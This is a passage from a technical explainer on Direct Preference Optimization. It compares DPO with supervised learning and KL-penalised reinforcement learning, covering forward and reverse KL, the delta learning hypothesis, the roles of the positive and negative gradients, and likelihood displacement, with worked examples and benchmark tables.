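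How far it goes depends on who wrote the rejected responses. As Pan and colleagues note, if they come from the reference model and β = 1, then $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancels and DPO's optimum is $\pi_w$, the same as for imitation. They also consider fixed preferred responses paired with rejected ones that the current policy keeps generating. Putting $\pi_l = \pi$ into the condition above, one finds that training comes to rest at

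$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_w(y)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

which is a compromise between the reference model and the preferred data. At β = 0.1 the good response ends up with a probability of 0.32, whereas DPO on the original rejected responses would give it more than 0.999. This agrees with a theorem of Pan and colleagues: for small β, DPO with such self-generated rejected responses is approximately supervised learning on the preferred ones with a weak KL penalty.

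### When DPO and reinforcement learning agree

Pan and colleagues show that DPO has the same optimum as KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the reward $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. So the two methods have the same optimum under independent draws if the true reward equals this log-ratio, up to a constant.

In ordinary preference data, the preferred and rejected responses are not independent, because each label depends on both. Suppose both responses come from a source $\mu$ and the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pairs in which $a$ is preferred to $b$ then occur with frequency proportional to $\mu(a)\mu(b)\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$. The odds that $a$ is preferred to $b$ are $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$, because $\mu$ cancels. The argument from pairs then gives $h = r$ plus a constant, so DPO's optimum is exactly $\pi^*$ for any source that covers all the responses.

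Pan and colleagues' formula, which uses the overall frequencies $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, gives a slightly different answer for such data. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, pairs drawn from the reference model in the example and β = 1, the good response has probability 0.83 at the true optimum and 0.81 under the formula. The formula fits better when the two responses come from separate models, as in the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 recipe. The reward that DPO learns there is how much more likely a response is under the large model than under the small one, which need not match what a human rater would value.

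DPO and PPO may not both reach the optimum they share. Rafailov and colleagues compared reward against KL divergence from the reference model over 22 training runs on a task of writing text with positive sentiment. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO received the true rewards, so errors in a reward model cannot explain the gap. PPO had probably not reached the best policy for its KL penalty.

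### Small β and thin data

Pan and colleagues report that developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. DPO's optimum then raises the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$, and any error in it, to a power between 10 and 33. In the example, 100 pairs contain on average 30 good responses among the preferred and 10 among the rejected. An estimate of the log-ratio from these counts has a standard error of about 0.34. An error of that size changes the weight of the good response by a factor of 1.4 at β = 1 and by a factor of 29 at β = 0.1.

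With 20 pairs, there is a 12% chance that the good response never appears among the rejected ones. The estimated ratio is then infinite, and the optimum gives the good response all the probability at any β. This sampling error happens to help, but with five pairs there is a 2% chance that the poor response gets all the probability in the same way.

In real datasets, however, a long response usually appears only once, so nearly every preferred response has never been rejected. As with raters who always agree, the loss then keeps falling as the margin grows. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* uses a similar step to prove that the two methods can give different results. When its condition for equivalence fails, a small shift away from the reinforcement-learning optimum widens the margin and lowers the DPO loss. The formula gives only the distribution that DPO moves towards, and in practice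 early stopping and the network's generalisation between similar responses determine where it ends up.

The loss also doesn't determine the total probability of the responses in the data. It depends only on differences in $h$ between these responses, so the policy can lower all their probabilities by the same factor and shift the freed probability to responses outside the data without changing the loss.

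Pan and colleagues seem to rule this out with a theorem that a response absent from the data keeps its probability after a DPO step. But they treat each response's log-ratio as a free quantity in the proof, ignoring that probabilities sum to one. The earlier four-response example is a counterexample, since A lost probability without being in the pair. With independent logits, absent responses keep their probabilities *relative to each other*, but even that fails in a network with shared parameters. The practical worry behind the theorem still applies, since DPO has no term that directly raises the probability of a good response missing from its pairs.

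### Forward and reverse KL

When a policy $\pi$ cannot match its target $q$ exactly, the result depends on how the loss measures the mismatch. The forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the target's responses. It becomes very large if the policy gives very low probability to responses that are common under the target, so minimising it is mass-covering, meaning that the policy spreads out to include all of the target's responses. The reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$, averages over the policy's own responses. It is large if the policy often produces responses that are very unlikely under the target, but omitting some of the target's responses increases it only a little. Minimising it is therefore called mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

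A target distribution might give two good responses a probability of 49.5% each and a bad one 1%, while the policy has to choose between two options.

| Policy (good, bad, good) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spread out: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The policy that gives the bad response a third of the time has a lower forward KL but a higher reverse KL than the policy that almost never gives one of the good responses. If a policy could represent the target exactly, both divergences could reach zero.

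Supervised learning minimises forward KL, as its loss shows. The rearranged objective in the derivation of DPO shows that KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Minimising forward KL towards $\pi^*$ would require sampling from $\pi^*$, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes as intractable. Reward-weighted regression avoids this by reweighting reference samples, which adds the variance already described.

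*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out how reverse KL leads to collapse when answers are simply valid or invalid. If $v(\pi)$ is the share of valid answers, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac{v(\pi)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

At β = 0.01, one percentage point of validity offsets a KL divergence of 1. Giving up half of a set of equally likely valid answers adds only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the divergence. A policy that produces half as many valid answers but has one percentage point higher validity is therefore closer to the optimum. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction for policies that cannot represent the optimum, in which every valid answer would keep its share.

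The direction of the KL penalty is a separate choice from the direction of the divergence to the optimum, and reversing it does not prevent concentration either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) bounds the probability left for inferior strategies under the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. If the best strategy starts with probability 0.6 and its reward is 1 higher than the others', then at β = 0.1 the others keep at most 4% between them, compared with about 0.003% under the usual penalty. The reversed penalty preserves more variety, but under either penalty the best strategy takes nearly all the probability when the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

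Textbook illustrations of mode-seeking usually show a single-peaked curve fitted to a target with several peaks. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that intuitions from that case can reverse for language models, whose distributions already have many peaks before preference training.

### Are on-policy sampling and negative gradients both mode-seeking?

Tajwar and colleagues use this distinction to unify their two axes, arguing that on-policy sampling and negative gradients both make training mode-seeking, whereas offline supervised learning is mass-covering. They support this with three lemmas, some stronger than others.

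Offline supervised learning on reference samples with non-negative weights $F$ minimises the forward KL divergence to the normalised distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}F$, with more emphasis on prompts where the average weight is high. This target equals $\pi^*$ only if $F$ is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$ for each prompt.

Tajwar and colleagues' lemma on on-policy methods covers both reinforcement learning and weighted supervised learning on new samples. For KL-penalised reinforcement learning, the proof is the rearrangement above. For the supervised methods, they assert without derivation that the loss is the same, but it generally isn't. Each full round of on-policy reward-weighted regression multiplies the policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so after $k$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(kr/\beta)$. With the rewards from the good-fair-poor example and β = 1, the probability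 of the good response goes from 0.60 to 0.81, 0.92 and 0.96 in three rounds. The policy equals $\pi^*$ after the first round, then keeps concentrating unless a further penalty stops it. These methods therefore seek modes without a negative gradient, but they do not minimise the reverse KL divergence to $\pi^*$.

For negative gradients, Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive methods such as DPO do not optimise reverse KL. What they prove concerns the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. In the notation for gradients used earlier, adding a negative gradient widens that gap in one small step by an extra amount proportional to

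$$c_2\big(\|g^-\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big)$$

If the rejected response is sampled from the current policy, the inner product averages to zero, so the extra amount is not negative for at least one choice of rejected response. (The published proof has $c_1$ in one place where the algebra gives $c_2$, but this does not affect the conclusion.) The lemma therefore states that suitable rejected responses exist, not that those in a given dataset are suitable. It is also stated for more than one step, but the proof uses the same gradients for training with and without the negative term, which is justified only for the first step because the two policies differ afterwards. A second part, on raising the probability of the preferred response, requires the average inner product to be zero or negative throughout training. This condition often fails when the preferred and rejected responses are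 similar.

The squeezing effect connects the lemma to the idea of a mode, which does not appear in the lemma itself. The effect favours whatever is most likely under the *current* policy, whether or not it has a high reward.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, reach the opposite classification. They show that DPO corresponds to minimising forward KL towards $\pi^*$, and conclude that a policy with limited capacity will spread over the optimum's peaks and the space between them. The pairwise loss partly supports this view, because it averages the log of the policy's predictions over the labels in the data, as supervised learning does. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) likewise obtains forward-KL guarantees for its own methods that maximise the likelihood of preferences. The two classifications can both hold, because Ji and colleagues describe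 the policy that a limited network would settle on, while Tajwar and colleagues study the earlier steps. DPO can therefore shift probability towards the policy's current most likely response before reaching a mass-covering minimum.

Tajwar and colleagues also compare the two divergences in the middle of training, for a policy $p$ with independent logits that can represent its target $q$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logit of response $y$ by

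$$\text{forward: } \eta\,\big[q(y)-p(y)\big] \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p(y)\Big[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big]$$

They prove that reverse KL reallocates probability more aggressively in several cases, with suitable constants that bound the current probabilities. Outside those bounds the factor $p(y)$ can reverse the result. Suppose the best response is one that the policy hardly ever writes:

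| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Target probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Logit change, forward KL (η = 1) | −0.80 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Logit change, reverse KL (η = 1) | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

Reverse KL raises the logit of response 2 three times as much as that of response 3, although response 2 is already almost at its target probability and the probability of response 3 has to grow eightyfold. Tajwar and colleagues recommend on-policy sampling mainly for problems where high-reward responses are unlikely under the reference model. If on-policy sampling helps there, the speed of reverse KL cannot be the whole reason, because reverse KL is slow for responses the policy rarely samples.

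## Does DPO beat supervised learning on the preferred responses?

Comparing DPO with supervised learning on the same fixed preference pairs tests what the rejected responses and the negative gradient add, although DPO also uses a reference model and a changing weight on each pair. Published results range from a clear win for DPO to a near-tie, except in one setting where supervised learning does better.

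### When good responses are improbable

Tajwar and colleagues began with a small bandit problem, meaning a one-shot choice, in which they knew the true reward exactly. The prompt is one token, the response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward is the average of the response tokens' individual scores. One reward function gives the highest scores to tokens that the reference model rarely produces, and a second gives them to tokens close to the model's most likely ones.

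One study compared offline best-of-N, reward-weighted regression and IPO on fixed data from the reference model. IPO has a negative gradient similar to DPO's. The study also tested best-of-N with an added loss term that lowers the probability of the worse responses. This is the cleanest test of the negative gradient, because the added term is the only difference from plain best-of-N. The term clearly improved best-of-N under both reward functions and brought it close to IPO. But when the best tokens were already likely, reward-weighted regression came closer to IPO, and when responses were a single token long, best-of-N beat IPO.

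A short calculation shows why imitation struggles when good responses are rare. If both responses in a pair are independent samples from the reference model, the preferred ones follow

$$\pi_w(y) = 2\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\;P(y \text{ beats another sample})$$

The last factor is at most 1, so imitation can at best double a response's probability, however good the response is. (Choosing the best of N samples raises the limit to N times.) If the reference model writes a response 1% of the time, imitation can raise that to about 2%. If that response's reward is 1 higher than every other response's, DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 gives it a probability of 99.6%. Imitation does much better when the reference model already writes the best response half the time, raising its probability to 75% if the labels are consistent.

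Tajwar and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with rewards that depend only on response length. The first task rewards shorter responses, which the reference model rarely writes. In the second, the best length is the dataset's average of 203, which the reference model often produces. The third again rewards short responses, but 95% of the training responses are cut to random, mostly short lengths, so the data differ from what the reference model writes. DPO beat supervised learning on the preferred responses in both tasks that reward short responses and performed about the same when the target was the average length. The limit of doubling cannot explain DPO's lead on the third task, where the training data already contained many short responses.

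Tajwar and colleagues then used more realistic preferences. For AlpacaFarm, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated both responses and a reward model labelled them. For UltraFeedback, they trained a Mistral-7B model on responses from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In both cases DPO raised the average reward more than supervised learning did. These experiments don't vary how likely the best responses are, so they don't test the proposed reason for DPO's lead. The researchers expect real preferences to resemble the harder tasks, because raters tend to favour responses longer than those the reference model usually writes. If the scoring model also favours longer responses, part of DPO's lead may come from writing more.

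On both datasets, supervised learning raised the log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected held-out responses, and the difference between the two hardly grew. DPO widened the difference on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, it raised the log-probabilities of the preferred responses and lowered those of the rejected ones. On AlpacaFarm, it lowered both, which is a case of likelihood displacement.

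### When the preferred responses are much better than the model's own

Pan and colleagues got a different result with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had supervised training but no preference training. For each prompt, they collected five responses and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low or worst, then built preference datasets from different combinations of ranks. Their main measure was length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares responses with those of a fixed opponent and the score corrects for length. The table gives their results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs.

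| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Supervised learning on best | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best over fresh samples | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

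Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred responses matters much more than that of the rejected ones. When they kept the best response as the preferred one, replacing a high-ranked rejected response with the worst raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 33.6 to 36.5. Replacing a low-ranked preferred response with the best, while keeping the worst response as the rejected one, raised it from 25.8 to 36.5.

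In the second comparison, improving the preferred response also widens the gap between it and the worst one. Further datasets separate these two effects. Better preferred responses added 7.1 or 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred responses identical added only 0.8 or 1.4 points.

These experiments were mainly designed to find which data suit DPO, but the table also compares DPO directly with supervised learning on the same preferred responses. DPO with best over worst beats supervised learning on all five benchmarks, by 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. With best over high, DPO falls 2.2 points behind on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly behind on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO's advantage here is therefore modest and depends on the rejected responses. Supervised learning alone gained 23 points on AlpacaEval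 2, because the best responses were much better than the starting model's own.

In the last row of the table, the rejected responses are new samples from the current policy. DPO then scores 37.6, compared with 35.8 for supervised learning. On a smaller set of Open Assistant prompts, DPO scores 19.0 and supervised learning scores 18.7.

The theorem that Pan and colleagues prove for such self-generated rejected responses (Theorem 4.5) predicts this near-tie. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is approximately $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\beta m}{4}$ when $\beta m$ is small. With only the constant half, the average update is

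$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]\Big)$$

and the second average is zero, because

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Each rejected sample still pushes on the policy, but across many samples the pushes cancel and leave the supervised gradient. The remaining part of the weight, $-\tfrac{\beta m}{4}$, adds the gradient of a KL penalty and slightly changes the strength of the supervised term. Training therefore approximately minimises

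$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}[\log\pi_\theta(y)] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

At β = 0.1, the penalty has a coefficient of 0.05 relative to the supervised loss. The approximation becomes inaccurate as margins grow. At $\beta m = 2$, for example, the true weight is 0.12 and the approximate weight is zero.

The cancellation depends on sampling the rejected responses from the current policy. If they come from a fixed source $\pi_l$, the same first-order calculation gives a step that reduces

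$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_l\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The first term pulls the policy towards the preferred responses, as supervised learning does, and the second pushes it away from the rejected ones. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ordinary DPO reduces to imitation.

### When the preferred responses are worse than the model's own

If the preferred responses are worse than what the model already writes, supervised learning on them tends to make the model worse. DPO may still help, because it also trains the model away from the rejected responses, which are worse still. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between two weak responses can be enough to improve a stronger model.

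They first removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and trained two Llama models on the rest. In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so that no preferred response was better than what it could already write. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

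| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | weak over weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | weak over weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | own over sibling's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

DPO scored up to 8.4 points higher than supervised learning on the preferred responses, mostly because supervised learning lowered the starting models' scores. DPO raised those scores by between 0.4 and 1.2 points. When Geng and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected labels in the last experiment, the score fell to 63.2, so the gain depends on which response is labelled as preferred.

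A toy experiment shows the extrapolation more clearly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised learning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading responses preferred over two-heading responses raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The preferred response in every pair had more headings, so the model learned to add headings without learning when to stop.

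Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on full preference training, starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The original Tülu 3 recipe uses responses from much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements. They instead used responses from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred and from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected, with no judge. DPO on these pairs raised the average score over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The 3B model scored 57.5, about the same as the starting model. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised the score to 59.3, although the 1.5B model scored only 45.8.

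The larger model does not always write the better response. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models, but training with GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average, 62.9.

To explain why two weak sources can teach a stronger model, Geng and colleagues analyse a linear classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of that angle for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. Raising the better teacher's labels and lowering the worse teacher's moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Along the true direction this difference is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however bad both teachers are. Training helps if

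$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. In high dimensions unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so $\varepsilon$ is usually small. The left side shrinks as the student improves, and overly long training fits the teachers' errors as well. The proof uses constant coefficients rather than DPO's shrinking weight, so it supports the principle of learning from a difference without describing DPO exactly.

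### Does relative quality reconcile the results?

Pan et al. and Geng et al. both trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which makes their results easier to compare. Geng et al. built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always using the larger model's responses as the preferred ones. Supervised learning on the preferred responses helped only when they came from a model stronger than Tülu, and it helped more the stronger that model was. For DPO, they took the best result for each preferred model across the smaller models that supplied the rejected responses. DPO helped even when the preferred responses came from models weaker than Tülu, but it gained little more once those responses reached Tülu's own level.

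Relative quality therefore explains when imitation helps, and why it worked so well with Pan and colleagues' best responses, but it does not explain the size of DPO's lead. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, DPO with preferred responses from the 3B model beat supervised learning on responses from the 72B model. They suggest that Tülu had already learned from such strong sources that further imitation added little. Yet in Pan and colleagues' experiment, imitation raised the same checkpoint's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 23 points. The disagreement is probably partly due to the choice of benchmarks, since that imitation slightly lowered the scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. An average over eleven benchmarks gives much less weight to the gain on AlpacaEval 2, which tests conversation.

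Pan and colleagues also argue that the quality of the preferred responses limits how well a model can perform after DPO. Geng and colleagues' results contradict this as a general rule. DPO raised Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.2 to 36.1 with preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, which itself scores 17.8. Tülu's new score is close to the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues reached with their best responses, although the two studies used different prompts and dataset sizes.

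The two studies may not conflict on the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues found that a larger gap improved DPO only up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pan and colleagues' gaps may all be above that threshold, so widening them further would do little, but they measured quality on a different scale.

DPO made Tülu worse on two of the 21 datasets, whereas supervised learning on the preferred responses improved it. In these datasets, the preferred responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or the 14B model. During DPO, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that the negative gradient was suppressing good behaviour, since the rejected responses were much better than Tülu's. The quality of the rejected responses relative to the model's own may therefore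 matter as well.

Olmo 3's developers took preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected responses from Qwen 3 0.6B. These pairs have the contrast that Geng and colleagues recommend, but they don't test the claim about weak preferred responses, because Qwen 3 32B is not a weak source. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its own best model as narrowing the gap to Qwen 3 32B. The developers report gains from DPO after supervised training, and larger gains from later reinforcement learning when DPO came first. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which reuses this kind of data, such pairs remain informative even when further imitation of the preferred responses would no longer help.

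Instella's developers at first found that DPO made their model less accurate than the supervised checkpoint. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The same recipe did not cause the problem in a dense model. The developers had tuned the mechanisms that balance load between experts for higher learning rates, and once they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved the mixture model. A poor DPO result can therefore come from the training setup rather than the preference data or the loss.

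A more serious objection concerns what DPO learns from only two writers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that a fixed pair of models differs in style as well as quality. Suppose the preferred model uses some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$. A classifier that sees only this feature can then identify the preferred response with accuracy

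$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 90% of preferred responses and 10% of rejected ones use bullet points, telling them apart by bullet points alone is right 90% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't remove this shortcut. If the use of bullet points is independent of everything else in the response, DPO's optimum at β = 1 would multiply the odds of using them by 81, which would raise their use from 50% in the reference model to 99%. This is the same extrapolation as in the experiment with bold headings, but applied to a feature nobody wanted.

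To test the objection, Curci and colleagues regenerated the responses in the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT with several fixed pairs of models, including Olmo 3's pair. Training on the original dataset, which had many writers and used a model as judge, raised the average score over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on the fixed-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average, even though the policies ranked the preferred response above the rejected one far more often during training. For one pair, a classifier given only formatting features separated preferred from rejected mathematics answers perfectly.

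The difference between 4.80 and −0.14 also reflects the judge and differences in response quality. Curci and colleagues isolated the effect of diversity better by drawing responses from nine models and ranking the models by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. Training on these responses beat training on the average fixed pair for three of four models, but by no more than 1.2 points. Geng and colleagues found that one fixed pair matched judged data on the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT, scoring 55.0 against 54.8. The two studies trained different models and used responses from different models, so it is unclear how often differences in style outweigh differences in quality. Curci and colleagues did not compare DPO with imitation, but their results suggest that DPO's ability to surpass its preferred responses also makes it sensitive to irrelevant differences between responses.

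### Which half of DPO's gradient does the work?

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure when during training the negative gradient contributes, which benchmark scores cannot show. Their method, endpoint probing, treats the finished model's answers to prompts outside the training set as the endpoints of training. At each saved checkpoint, they calculate whether the next update would make these answers more or less likely.

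For a small step, the change in the endpoints' log-probability is proportional to an inner product of gradients. Inner products add up, so the effect of a DPO update splits exactly into two parts. Writing $g_{\mathrm{end}}$ for the gradient of an endpoint's log-probability and $w$ for the weight of a training pair, the scores are

$$\delta^+ = w\,\langle g_{\mathrm{end}}, g^+\rangle \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta^- = -\,w\,\langle g_{\mathrm{end}}, g^-\rangle$$

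A positive score means this half of the update moves the model towards its final answers. The sum of the scores agreed almost perfectly with the actual effect of single steps. Tracking log-probabilities during training, as Ren and Sutherland did, shows only the combined effect of the two halves.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback. On new UltraFeedback prompts, the positive gradient moved the model towards the endpoints and the negative gradient had no clear effect of its own. On helpfulness prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF, the positive gradient moved the model towards the endpoints early in training and the negative gradient moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar transition.

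The early phase is expected, because most fluent responses are similar enough that their gradients overlap. Raising or lowering the probability of one therefore tends to move the probability of the endpoints in the same direction. The squeezing effect may contribute to the later reversal. Wang and colleagues generated the endpoints by always taking the most likely token, and lowering the probability of rejected responses that are already improbable favours the most likely tokens. But this would not explain why the reversal is absent for UltraFeedback prompts.

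An endpoint is what the model ended up writing, which isn't necessarily good, so a gradient that opposes the endpoints could be either interfering with training or usefully restraining it. To find out which, Wang and colleagues removed the negative gradient early in training and, in a separate run, the positive gradient late in training. Both changes lowered the win rate. The researchers conclude that each gradient acts as a regulariser while the other sets the direction.

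The lower win rates show that the removed gradients were useful, but regularisation is only one possible reason. Removing one half also changes the size of each update and every later state of the model. The ablation removed each half only while it opposed the endpoints, so it doesn't show which half contributes more to the final win rate.

Wang and colleagues also tried shifting the emphasis gradually from the preferred to the rejected responses. Their controlled DPO multiplies the positive gradient by $2(1-\lambda)$ and the negative gradient by $2\lambda$, and raises $\lambda$ over training. It achieved higher average win rates than ordinary DPO on Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B. This result fits the probing scores but seems to conflict with the ablation, because a schedule that starts at $\lambda = 0$ begins with almost no negative gradient. Perhaps even a weak negative gradient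 early in training is enough to restrain the positive one, while the ablation removed it for the whole early phase.

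## Why can DPO make the preferred response less likely?

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. The margin is 10 if the log-probability of the preferred response rises by 5 and that of the rejected one falls by 5, but it is also 10 if they fall by 5 and 15 respectively. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 in both cases, but the preferred response becomes 148 times as likely in the first case and 1/148 as likely in the second.

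Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this fall likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. It is common but not inevitable. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, it occurred on AlpacaFarm but not on UltraFeedback.

### Overlapping gradients

Because the two responses share network parameters, a DPO update that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the preferred response less likely if their gradients overlap. DPO gives the two gradients equal coefficients, so this happens when the inner product $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. The margin still grows, at a rate proportional to $\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the preferred response can become less likely only if the rejected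 response has the longer gradient. The table gives the rates of change when the preferred gradient has length 1 and the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.8.

| Length of rejected gradient | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.44 | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| 1.0 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| 1.5 | −0.20 | −1.05 | +0.85 |

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this coupling gradient entanglement and show that it affects margin-based losses generally. The usual training procedure makes the case in the third row likely. Many developers first run supervised training on the preferred responses, which makes their tokens probable, and probable tokens have smaller gradients on the logits than improbable ones. If the rejected response is long, its gradient also sums over more tokens.

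*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) identified a special case in which the two responses share most of their tokens. Suppose the preferred answer to an arithmetic problem ends in "12 apples" and the rejected one in "14 apples". The model gives "apples" a probability of 0.95 after the correct number and 0.70 after the wrong one. By the softmax rule, the positive gradient raises the logit of "apples" by 0.05 units and the negative gradient lowers it by 0.30. If the network treats the two contexts as nearly the same, the decrease outweighs the increase in both, and "apples" becomes less likely after "12" too.

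### Similar hidden representations

Razin and colleagues traced the overlap to the model's internal vectors. Before choosing a token, the network condenses the prompt and the text so far into a hidden state $h$. The output layer stores one vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of $W_z$ and $h$. Their analysis treats hidden states as freely trainable, which leaves out the architecture that computes them. For a single pair with one-token responses, the log-probability of the preferred token then changes at a rate proportional to

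$$\Big\langle W_{y^+} - \sum_z \pi(z)\,W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\Big\rangle + \big(1 - \pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-)\big)\|h\|^2$$

The second term comes from training the output layer and is never negative. If the hidden state stayed fixed, the preferred token's probability could not fall, just as it could not with independent logits. The first term comes from training the hidden state and can be negative. By their theorem, the preferred token's probability falls faster when its unembedding is more aligned with the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens are aligned with the difference between those two. Those other tokens gain probability instead.

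DPO can also favour the opposite of the preferred answer. Suppose training prefers "No" over "Never" but can change only one coordinate of the hidden state, and raising that coordinate by 1 adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 1 from "No" and subtracts 2 from "Never". This change widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by 1, which lowers the loss, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to "No".

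| | Yes | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

"No" is a weaker denial than "Never", so moving away from "Never" along this coordinate also moves the model towards "Yes".

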